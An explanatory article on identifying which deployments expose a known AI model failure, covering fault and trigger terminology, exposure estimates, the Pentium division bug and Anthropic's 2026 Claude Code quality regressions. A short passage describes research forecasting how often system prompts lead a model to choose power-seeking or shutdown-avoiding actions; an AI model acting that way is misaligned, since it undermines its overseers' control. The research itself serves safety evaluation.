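# Identifying which deployment conditions expose a known model failure

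## Known failures, triggers and deployments

A known failure of an AI model is a wrong or harmful behaviour that someone has observed and described at least once, even if nobody understands its cause. Such failures usually occur only under some conditions. For example, a failure may occur only in long sessions, on one type of chip, or when the model has access to a particular tool. When a failure is discovered, the developer (the organisation that makes the model, and often also serves it) and the operators (the organisations that build it into their own products or processes) therefore have to work out which deployments it will affect, and how often.

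Each of those places is a deployment, meaning one model in one context, with its version, settings, instructions, tools, serving platform and users. Two companies that rent the same model have two deployments, and so does one company that runs the model in both a chat window and an unattended batch job.

### Fault, trigger and failure

Engineers settled most of the vocabulary for this problem long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause, established or presumed. An error is the wrong internal state between fault and failure. It may never reach the user, because the system may overwrite it or a redundant part may compensate for it. A fault that produces no error is dormant, and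 most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. The trigger is the condition of use that activates a dormant fault and so leads to a visible failure.

Suppose the software that serves a model has a memory-freeing routine that wrongly discards the operator's opening instructions once a conversation passes 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A law firm uses the model to review contracts and instructs it to cite only documents in the case file. A contract with its annexes often exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the model then starts citing court cases from outside the file, some of which do not exist. A parcel company uses the same version of the model, on the same servers, to tell customers where their packages are. Its conversations end after about 2,000 tokens. Both deployments have the defect, but only the law firm's conversations get long enough to trigger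 it, which happens daily.

The parcel company avoids the failure only because of how it uses the model. If it starts pasting each customer's full correspondence into the conversation, it may cross the threshold even though the developer has changed nothing.

A failure's trigger is different from its symptom, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, a study of an operating system, the IBM researchers Chillarege and Bassin (1995) treat them as independent. One trigger can lead to a hang, an error message or wrong output, and many triggers can lead to the same symptom. The law firm would report that the model invents citations. This describes the symptom accurately but leaves out length, and models invent citations for many other reasons.

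Chillarege and Bassin also use "trigger" for a broad condition or activity, rather than the exact sequence of events that each fault needs. This is the useful level of detail for operators, who can find out whether they run very long conversations even if they know nothing about the memory routine.

Meeting the trigger does not always produce the failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can reproduce its activation and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. They say most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Some conditions arise only when the load on the system exceeds a certain level. AI models add further randomness. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues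 (2026) point out that a model may behave in a range of ways under the same input conditions. So a trigger often only raises the chance of a failure, and one long conversation without an invented citation would not show that the law firm's deployment is free of the problem.

### The layers of a deployment and who can see them

A fault can be in one layer of a deployment and its trigger can come from another. The lowest layer is the model itself, a set of numbers called weights that training produces. The serving software above it loads the weights onto hardware, shares memory and processors among simultaneous requests, and turns the model's output into text. The next layer is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The remaining layers are the instructions, the tools and data that the model can access, and the users with their habits.

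The serving layer deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs in five widely used open-source serving programs, from reports filed up to December 2024. It attributes the abundance of bugs partly to the variety of hardware and settings these programs must support, from server clusters to phones and browsers, and partly to their complicated methods for saving memory and time. Over 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash: wrong output, a missing feature, slowness, a hang, or an undetected internal anomaly. Signs of wrong output included garbled characters, incoherent text, repeated passages and answers of abnormal length. A user who sees one of these will reasonably blame the model, even though its weights may be fine.

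The 35% comes from public bug trackers. People probably report crashes more readily than odd answers, so the true share could well be higher. The study did not cover developers' private serving systems.

Harnesses have faults of their own. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in LLM agents (systems in which a language model acts through tools), has separate categories for bugs in prompts and bugs in parsing, where the agent's code misreads what the model wrote. Tools can trigger a failure even when the model has no defect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead.

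Faults also look different at each level of a system. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which one component's failure acts as an external fault on the component that relies on it. When the serving software loses instructions, that failure is an external fault for the harness, and the lawyer at the top of the chain sees a court case that does not exist.

The table shows who can usually see what in a common arrangement, where the developer serves the model over a network and the operator writes the harness.

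| Layer | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full access, with training records and change logs | A version name | A product name, at most |
| Serving software and hardware | Full access | Response times and error codes | Slowness or outages |
| Harness | Only the requests that it sends | Full access | Almost nothing |
| Instructions | The text in each request, for as long as logs last | Full access | Their own prompts |
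| Tools and data | Tool descriptions and results that pass through the model | Permissions, versions, tool errors | Accounts they have opened to the model, software on their own machine |
| Users and their habits | Number, length and timing of requests | Tasks, customers, working routines | Their own sessions |

What each party can see changes under other arrangements. An operator that runs open weights on its own machines can also see the serving layer, while the developer can no longer see almost anything. A developer that sells a finished product is its own operator and can see most of what the table lists, but not the user's machine or purposes.

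No party has full access to every row. In the invented case, the developer can count the conversations that pass 100,000 tokens but does not know that a citation outside the case file is a failure. The law firm knows which citations are wrong but cannot inspect the memory routine. Neither can tell from its own records whether the parcel company is at risk.

Even the developer may no longer have the relevant data when an investigator looks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no such data by default. These agreements protect confidential material, but they can also rule out a thorough investigation later. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components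 and incidents among the field-wide difficulties. They add that it is hard to keep logs across distributed infrastructure. Testing before release does not fill the gap, since most of it takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use.

### IBM's list of triggers

IBM had a version of this problem with its mainframe software, which ran at many customers' sites under conditions that IBM's test laboratories had not reproduced. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) proposed that engineers label every defect along several independent dimensions, including its type, which the programmer determines from the fix, and its trigger, the condition that allowed the defect to surface. A service engineer at the customer's site can often identify the trigger before anyone has found the faulty code, so the trigger is available earlier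 than the type. An inquiry into an AI failure often starts at the same point, when people can describe the behaviour but have not yet found its cause.

The 1992 paper explains the idea, and Chillarege and Bassin set out the categories in 1995. Six of these categories concern the whole system and its surroundings. The parallels in the right-hand column are modern illustrations and not part of IBM's scheme.

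| Trigger | Condition under which the fault surfaces | A parallel in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The system is handling an earlier error | The harness retries after a tool call times out |
| Start and restart | The system starts up, or comes back after a shutdown or failure | A user resumes a saved session |
| Workload volume or stress | The system runs at or near a resource limit | Many requests share one processor |
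| Hardware configuration | The hardware is unusual or unanticipated | Some requests go to a different type of chip |
| Software configuration | The combination of software is unusual or unanticipated | A new library version meets an old harness |
| Normal mode | No special condition | Any ordinary request |

The restart row is closely related to the idle-session bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fault that surfaces in normal mode, without any special condition, affects every deployment that contains it, so there is no need to sort those deployments into affected and unaffected.

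Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* still uses nearly the same list for its work on software, but replaces "normal mode" with "blocked test".

In IBM's data, boundary conditions (values at the edge of what the code allows for) were the main trigger for a class of defects that corrupted memory in MVS, a mainframe operating system. Engineers commonly believed the main trigger was timing, but when researchers classified the defects that customers had reported, timing accounted for only 12.4%. Testing on many hardware configurations, the obvious remedy for timing defects, would have been a worse use of effort than reading the code with boundaries in mind. Triggers also differed between products of the same kind. Stress and workload accounted for most of the triggers in the database DB2, while those in the older database IMS were spread much more evenly. Chillarege and colleagues thought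 it likely that DB2 was still being exposed to new environments.

The list of six triggers is not enough by itself. Chillarege and Bassin classified 2,770 faults that customers had met in an operating system over two years, and only 720 of them, about a quarter, had one of the six triggers. The rest fell under triggers that IBM associated with design review and with testing of individual functions. Many of these concern how people used the product, such as running commands in a certain sequence, combining commands that interact, or entering unusual or invalid parameter values. Asking customers only about load, hardware and configuration would have missed most of the faults. One of the review triggers is the "rare situation", and Chillarege and Bassin note that circumstances that are rare for most customers can be routine for a particular group of them. This applies directly to AI deployments,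 where contracts of 100,000 tokens are one such circumstance.

Different triggers also peaked at different times after release. Start and restart faults surfaced almost at once. Workload faults appeared only in the second year, which the authors took as a sign that customers did not push their systems to the limit before then. Hardware faults were most likely well into that year, presumably when customers upgraded their machines. These findings come from one product on 1990s mainframes, and the timing will not carry over to AI models that developers replace within months. But the use of AI models should also change after release and bring new triggers, so a first few months with few failures is weak evidence that a deployment is safe.

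Chillarege and Bassin could sort faults by trigger afterwards because IBM's service staff recorded enough of each failure's circumstances for someone else to recreate it. Recent research on AI software classifies bugs differently. Liu and colleagues use symptom and root cause, while *When Agents Fail* uses type, root cause, effect and component. Neither scheme labels the trigger separately, so these studies provide no AI equivalent of IBM's percentages, and an investigator has to propose triggers case by case.

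### The possible answers and the order of the inquiry

A deployment is affected by a known failure if it contains the fault and meets the trigger. It is not affected if it lacks the fault, for instance because it runs another version, or if the trigger cannot occur in it. Otherwise, its status is not yet known. Vendors of ordinary software publish similar status labels for security vulnerabilities.

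Recording the reason along with the answer helps. A deployment without the fault stays unaffected until somebody changes the version or the platform. A deployment that has the fault but never meets the trigger stays unaffected only until its use changes, as the parcel company's might. "We have seen no failures" does not justify "not affected", since the fault may be dormant, or active but unnoticed. Until someone has checked for the fault or the trigger, the right label is "not yet known".

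The inquiry itself has six steps, which the invented case can illustrate:

1. **Describe the failure.** The law firm records what the model did, what it should have done, and the version and circumstances, and keeps its guesses about the cause separate.
2. **Propose a trigger.** The firm compares sessions that failed with similar ones that did not, and notices that the invented citations come only from its longest files.
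3. **Estimate exposure.** The developer works out how often each deployment passes the suspected length, and so how many failures each should expect.
4. **Gather reports.** The developer asks operators about the condition and about the failure, including operators who have not complained.
5. **Confirm.** Engineers check the logs and try to produce the failure just above the suspected threshold and to avoid it just below.
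6. **Notify.** The developer publishes an applicability statement, a notice of which versions, platforms and uses the failure affects.

The developer makes the estimate before collecting reports so that it knows whom to ask and can check the replies against the estimate. If the parcel company reported that its model had also begun to ignore its instructions, but in conversations of 2,000 tokens, then either length is not the whole trigger or a second fault has the same symptom, and the developer would return to step two. When a failure is dangerous, the developer has good reason to warn operators well before step five, while most deployments are still marked "not yet known".

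## Estimating exposure from a pattern of use

Once a developer suspects a trigger, it can estimate how many failures each deployment should expect. It needs to know how the operator's use divides among conditions, how often the failure occurs under each condition, and how much the operator uses the model in total. Suppose a share p₁ of requests falls under one condition and a fraction f₁ of those requests fail, and so on for k conditions. The deployment's failure rate is then

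λ = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

Over V requests, the operator should expect V × λ failures. If requests fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − λ)^V, which is about 63% when the expected number is one.

The conditions have to cover all use without overlapping, so that the shares add up to 1. Long sessions and busy servers can coincide, so an analyst who suspects both needs four conditions: long and busy, long and quiet, short and busy, short and quiet. Use can be counted in requests, conversations or hours of running time, as long as the shares, the failure rates and the volume are all based on the same unit.

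Software engineers call this list of shares an operational profile. John Musa, who described the method in 1993, used the term for the set of operations a program offers, each with its probability of occurring in customers' use. Engineers used these profiles to test each operation in proportion to its expected use. Soyer and Özekici (2003), in *Reliability of software with an operational profile*, model use as a random process that moves between operations, where failure behaviour depends on the current operation. Failures may therefore cluster while the system is performing an operation that tends to trigger the fault.

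An operator can build a profile by listing its groups of users, then the tasks each group performs, then the conditions under which each task runs. A list of tasks alone is usually too coarse. For example, "review a contract" covers both a two-page lease and a merger agreement with forty annexes, but only the merger agreement is likely to exceed a length threshold.

### The Pentium division bug

A 1994 dispute shows how much an exposure estimate depends on the assumed pattern of use. Intel's Pentium processor occasionally gave wrong answers when dividing floating-point numbers (the format computers use for fractions and very large numbers). Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days.

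The Pentium divided roughly as people do on paper, but it found two binary digits of the answer at each step. It used the leading digits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up a guess for those digits in a table of 2,048 entries. The guess could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. It then multiplied the guess by the divisor and subtracted the product from the remainder. A later step could correct a slightly wrong guess, but five entries that should have held 2 held 0, and the method could not recover from an error that large.

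Intel blamed a faulty script for the five missing entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is based on a microscope examination of the chip's circuits, attributes the omission to a mathematical mistake and counts 16 missing entries. The other 11 have no effect, so no input exposes them.

*How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) explains that a divisor can trigger the five harmful entries only if it begins with one of five bit patterns followed by a string of ones. In decimal terms, it must be very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or below one of these multiplied or divided by a power of two. For example, 2.9999995 is a dangerous divisor, but 3 is safe. The error also depends on the number being divided. One example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 (which is one less than 3 × 2²⁰). Multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return the original number, but a faulty Pentium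 returned 4,195,579 without any warning.

In a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely to occur in a division. This gives a failure rate of 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 wrong result in 9 billion divisions, and Gwennap reports that more than a trillion test cases agreed with this rate. Intel then assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 independent divisions a day. Such a user would get one wrong result in about 8.8 million days, or about 24,000 years at 365 days a year, somewhat less than the 27,000 years that Intel published.

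IBM Research (1994) disputed both assumptions. Spreadsheets calculate with prices and percentages, and simple arithmetic on such numbers often produces dangerous divisors. For example, subtracting 1.1 from 4.1 in binary gives a result very slightly below 3. IBM's researchers added and subtracted random dollar amounts and divided short decimals, and found that between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250 of the results were dangerous divisors. They used 1 in 1,000 as their estimate. They also estimated that a dangerous divisor gives a wrong answer with about 1 in 100,000 numerators. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 wrong result in 100 million divisions.

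IBM estimated the number of divisions a user performs from the chip's speed. A 90 MHz Pentium executes about 75 million instructions a second, and IBM assumed that one instruction in 16,000 is a division, which gives about 4,700 divisions a second. Fifteen minutes of calculation a day is therefore 4.2 million divisions. At one error per 100 million divisions, an error occurs every 24 days.

Swapping one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes. The two mixed rows below are calculated from the companies' figures, and the last row uses Gwennap's upper figure for engineering programs.

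| Assumptions | Wrong results | Divisions a day | Average time between wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 24,000 years |
| IBM's data, Intel's volume | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 270 years |
| Intel's data, IBM's volume | 1 in 9 billion | 4.2 million | 6 years |
| IBM | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |
| Engineering, double precision | 1 in 9 billion | 100 million | 3 months |

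IBM's assumption about the data raises the failure rate by a factor of about 88, and its assumption about volume raises the number of divisions by a factor of about 4,200. Together they account for the whole gap, a factor of roughly 370,000. So most of the disagreement was about how many divisions people do, although IBM's argument about the bit patterns of everyday numbers is the more striking part of its report.

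Gwennap thought IBM's figure of 4.2 million divisions a day was absurd. Most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second, so hardly anyone would keep one dividing at full speed for fifteen minutes a day. More importantly, a recalculation mostly repeats earlier divisions, because few of the numbers have changed. The Pentium gives the same answer to the same division every time, so repeating a safe division adds no risk. IBM should have counted only distinct divisions, and Gwennap found it implausible that a spreadsheet would go through 4.2 million different numbers in a day.

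He also objected to IBM's failure rate. IBM had left out ordinary whole numbers, which are the most common operands and do not trigger the fault, so he treated 1 in 100 million as an extreme upper bound. More than 80% of the errors fell beyond the sixth digit, where a typical spreadsheet user would not notice them. He argued that many more users would have noticed errors if they were as frequent as IBM claimed. But the chip gave no warning and most of the errors were too small to see, which weakens this last argument.

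Gwennap thought the bug could harm some users. Programs for structural mechanics or circuit analysis could perform up to 100 million divisions a day. Even at Intel's failure rate, such a program would give a wrong result about every three months, or about once a year at single precision, which keeps fewer digits. Someone doing 9 billion divisions a day would get one every day. He advised engineers to get a corrected chip and mathematicians to stop using the faulty one for such work.

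The Pentium bug's error rate is "extraordinarily dependent on the application", Pratt told the Stanford University News Service in *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) measured how much the rate depends on the data. He started a program with only the number 1 and had it add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, feeding its results back in. It made 12 division errors in 50 million divisions, about 1 in 4 million. He then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided one by another. About 1 division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. At 1,000 divisions a day, which is Intel's own figure, the first rate would give a wrong answer every 11 years, and the second would give two to three a day.

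The formula estimates how often a fault produces a wrong result, but not how many further errors follow when that result is reused. In Pratt's random program, wrong results stayed in the database and entered later calculations, and at one point they led to about 1,700 further errors without any new faulty divisions. An operator whose system stores and reuses its outputs has to add these later errors separately.

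Evidence from actual use suggests that few people met the bug by accident. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, from the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, reports no natural occurrence of it in their large set of routine tests. In *Pentium Division Bug Affair*, Cleve Moler recalls that his company, MathWorks, offered a version of its program MATLAB that detected and corrected faulty divisions. A few dozen people asked for it, and none reported a warning that they had not deliberately provoked. If thirty of them had done 100 million divisions a day for three months, Gwennap's figures would predict about thirty warnings. Presumably they did far fewer divisions or did not report the warnings.

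The same failure rate produces frequent errors across all the chips a manufacturer has sold. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty chips. If each did 1,000 random divisions a day, some Pentium would give a wrong answer about every two days, even though each owner could expect to wait 24,000 years. When Intel at first questioned callers about their work before replacing a chip, it was reasoning about the individual owner. A developer whose model serves millions of people has to consider both how often each user will see a failure and how often one will occur across all users.

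### How unevenly faults cause failures

Intel and IBM were arguing about a single fault, but a large program contains many, and some cause failures far more often than others. Ed Adams of IBM studied this in "Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products" (1984), using years of records from nine large systems. According to *metrics programs*, a text on software measurement, his results were very similar across the systems. In each, about 34% of the known faults caused failures only very rarely, while a tiny proportion caused most of the failures that customers experienced.

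Adams wanted to know when a customer should install a fix for a fault that has not yet caused them trouble. Installation takes time, and the fix may contain errors of its own. The benefit depends on how many failures the fault would otherwise cause that customer, and this number is the exposure. Adams found that most of the benefit came from fixing a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent failures, which customers naturally found early in the life of the code. He concluded that, for most faults found after the code had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait until the problem occurred and fix it then.

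The word "typical" matters here because, as Chillarege and Bassin noted, a trigger that is rare for most customers can be routine for a few. Adams's rule also assumes that the customer notices the failure and can repair the damage, which would not be true if, for example, an agent deleted a database.

*Software reliability* ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors also varied widely. It concluded that this variation invalidated many of the reliability models popular at the time.

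Few studies can measure such rates. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most collections of fault reports do not record the number of users or any other measure of use. Adams had a measure of use because IBM charged its customers by machine usage. Developers that charge for their models by the token have a comparable record, so they can calculate failures per unit of use, which is not possible from a list of complaints alone.

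### Two operators of the same model

The law firm and the parcel company from the earlier example show how the formula works for a language model. The memory fault affects only conversations over 100,000 tokens. Suppose it makes the model lose its instructions more often when the servers are busy, and that models occasionally depart from their instructions for unrelated reasons. The figures in the table are invented.

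| Condition | Conversations that fail | Law firm's share of use | Parcel company's share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 tokens | 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 100% |
| Over 100,000 tokens, servers quiet | 1 in 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Over 100,000 tokens, servers busy | 1 in 10 | 5% | 0% |

The law firm's failure rate is 0.85 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.6%. With 200 conversations a day, it should expect 1.2 failures a day. The parcel company's rate is only 0.001%, but with 50,000 conversations a day it should expect a failure every two days. None of these failures comes from the memory fault. If the developer asked both companies whether their model ever ignored its instructions, both would truthfully answer yes.

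Averaging over all customers would hide the problem. Together the two companies have about 1.7 failures in 50,200 conversations a day, or 1 in 29,500. If the developer applied that rate to the law firm's 200 daily conversations, it would predict one failure every five months.

The calculation also shows that the share of long conversations on busy servers is the number most worth measuring. These conversations make up 5% of the law firm's use and cause 83% of its failures. If their true share were 10%, with the extra 5% taken from the short conversations, the firm would have 2.2 failures a day. A similar mistake in dividing the short conversations among tasks would hardly change the result.

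Now suppose the parcel company starts pasting in customers' full correspondence, and 0.1% of its conversations pass 100,000 tokens at busy hours. This adds 5 failures a day, more than four times the law firm's total, even though long conversations are 150 times rarer in the parcel company's profile than in the law firm's.

### What zero observed failures can establish

Often the developer's only evidence about the failure rate under a condition is a test in which no failures occurred, but this is enough to estimate an upper bound on the rate. If each request fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence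 that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions the tester sampled. If the law firm tries 3,000 short conversations, it has a 97% chance of seeing no failure, in which case the rule gives a bound of 0.1%. That bound is valid for a deployment without long files, but the firm's actual rate in daily use is six times higher. Asking the same question 3,000 times would be even worse, since it tests only one prompt. For the same reason, Intel's trillion test cases established the error rate for random numbers very precisely but could not establish the rate for a spreadsheet full of prices.

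The bound cannot be lower than the share of use that falls under untested conditions. If that share is 0.1%, every request in it might fail, so no amount of testing elsewhere can bring the bound below 1 in 1,000. A tester who knows of such a condition can sample it heavily and then weight the result by the condition's true share of use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, discussed below, describes this method under its usual name, importance sampling.

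The rule of three also assumes that the tester chooses the number of tests in advance. In practice, developers look at results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound remains valid however the developer decides when to stop. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a bound based on the Good-Turing estimator, the classic way to estimate the chance of meeting an unseen species.

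Li and colleagues' basic guarantee requires test tasks drawn at random from the deployment's own distribution. They extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution, provided the difference is known, which still requires knowing the operational profile. For failures the developer already knows about, they point to Williams and colleagues (2026), who run a new model on a stream of user interactions and estimate how often each known failure occurs.

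### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

For a failure that occurs once in ten million requests, the rule of three would require 30 million tests without a failure to confirm that the rate is no higher. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from a few hundred or thousand queries, even if none of those queries produces the failure when run once.

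Their method relies on the randomness of a model's output. The same query may yield a safe answer on most attempts and a harmful one on one attempt in 10,000. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. In the exposure formula, each query is a separate condition whose failure rate is its elicitation probability, so the expected number of failures is the sum of these probabilities over all the queries in the deployment.

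Much of this sum often comes from a few very dangerous queries, which a small test may not include. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries in the test:

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line through the ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.
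4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits the failure with probability 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the failure about once in 60 attempts.

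In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to schedule repairs.

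Another experiment comes closer to comparing deployments. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator uses to adapt a model to its product, for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. They then forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make the model choose a harmful action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. This suggests that a developer could sample some of its operators' instructions and estimate how bad the worst of the rest will be, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in real work.

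Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, while popular models receive billions of queries. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. The line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast varies with which queries happen to be sampled. A trigger unlike any query in the sample, such as a 100,000-token conversation when the sample contains only short questions, may leave no sign in those ten points.

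Two papers from 2026 build on this approach. One of them, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen danger level as 1 − pⁿ, where p is the share of queries that stay below that level. The paper splits 7,725 queries, made up of 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, into 30% for estimation and 70% to represent deployment. The estimates matched the larger part well, but this is an extrapolation of little more than a factor of two. If no query in the sample exceeds the danger level, the observed p is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero for any n, so larger extrapolations need a fitted tail.

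*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that a fixed forecasting method, again based on extreme value theory, predicts their worst cases more accurately. Training repeatedly splits the tasks at random into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment. A random split gives both sets the same mix of tasks, so an operator whose use differs from the training tasks would still need to check the forecast against its own usage profile.

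## Usage mode: session length, settings and tasks

Many of the conditions in an exposure estimate are part of the usage mode, which covers how long sessions last, which settings people choose, what tasks they give the model, and whether a person is watching. Operators can describe all of this themselves, so it is a good place to start looking for what triggers the failure.

Claude Code is a well-documented example. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three unrelated changes. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents.

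| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The user keeps the default |
| Older reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The session continues after more than an hour idle |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Coding under the new prompt |

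### The three changes to Claude Code

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make it easier to switch back to high, but most users stayed on medium. The affected users were therefore those who had left their settings alone, and they would have answered no if an investigator had asked whether they had changed any recently.

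The second change was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent input to make the next request cheaper and faster, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that pays to have the whole conversation processed again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which the first message after an hour's pause in a 900,000-token session would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

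Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by dropping old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The software did the following instead:

1. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, every later request told the API (the interface through which programs call the model) to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
2. The model carried on working, with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.
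3. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, this counted as a new turn, and the model lost even its reasoning about the current step.
4. This continued until the user ended the process.

Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The altered requests also kept missing the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why other users complained that their usage limits ran out too quickly.

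A long break triggered this bug, regardless of the session's length. A short session with a long lunch break would set it off, but five hours of continuous work would not. Since long sessions are more likely to include a long break, engineers who surveyed users about session length would probably have found a correlation and focused on the wrong variable. The harm also depended on how much work followed the break. Anthropic had meant to clear the reasoning once, so the bug made no difference until the second turn after the user returned.

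The third change was a system prompt instruction to write less, which Anthropic added when it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April because the model tends to be wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ reports one user's claim that the instruction was still in the prompt afterwards. If so, that user was still exposed to it after the date in the table.

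Anthropic does not name the evaluation, so operators cannot tell which of their tasks suffered most. They would also have had trouble measuring the drop themselves. If an operator's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, the operator would need about 2,900 tasks from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams complete that many comparable tasks in four days.

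### Why the complaints looked like a general decline

All three changes were in the harness, which set the effort level and system prompt and controlled how much reasoning was kept. The model's weights and the API were unchanged. Operators that called the API from their own harness made these choices themselves, so their deployments did not contain the faults. Operators that had built on the Agent SDK were affected, even though their requests also went through the API. Asking operators which harness sent their requests would therefore have been a better way to screen for the faults than asking whether they used the API.

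The overlapping dates gave different users quite different experiences. Consider three invented programmers who all use Opus 4.6:

- Ana keeps the default effort and never leaves a session idle. Her results get worse on 4 March, recover on 7 April and get worse again on 16 April.
- Ben sets the effort to high but leaves his sessions open overnight. He has trouble from 26 March to 10 April, and again from 16 April.
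- Chloe sets the effort to high and works in short bursts. She notices nothing until 16 April.

Users who compared their experiences would disagree about when the problem began, what it looked like and whether it had stopped. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that it could not at first tell the reports apart from normal variation in user feedback.

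Pooling more data does not necessarily help identify the cause of a failure. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This trend across all sessions is good evidence that something had changed, but an analyst would have to split the sessions by effort setting, longest pause and date to separate the three causes.

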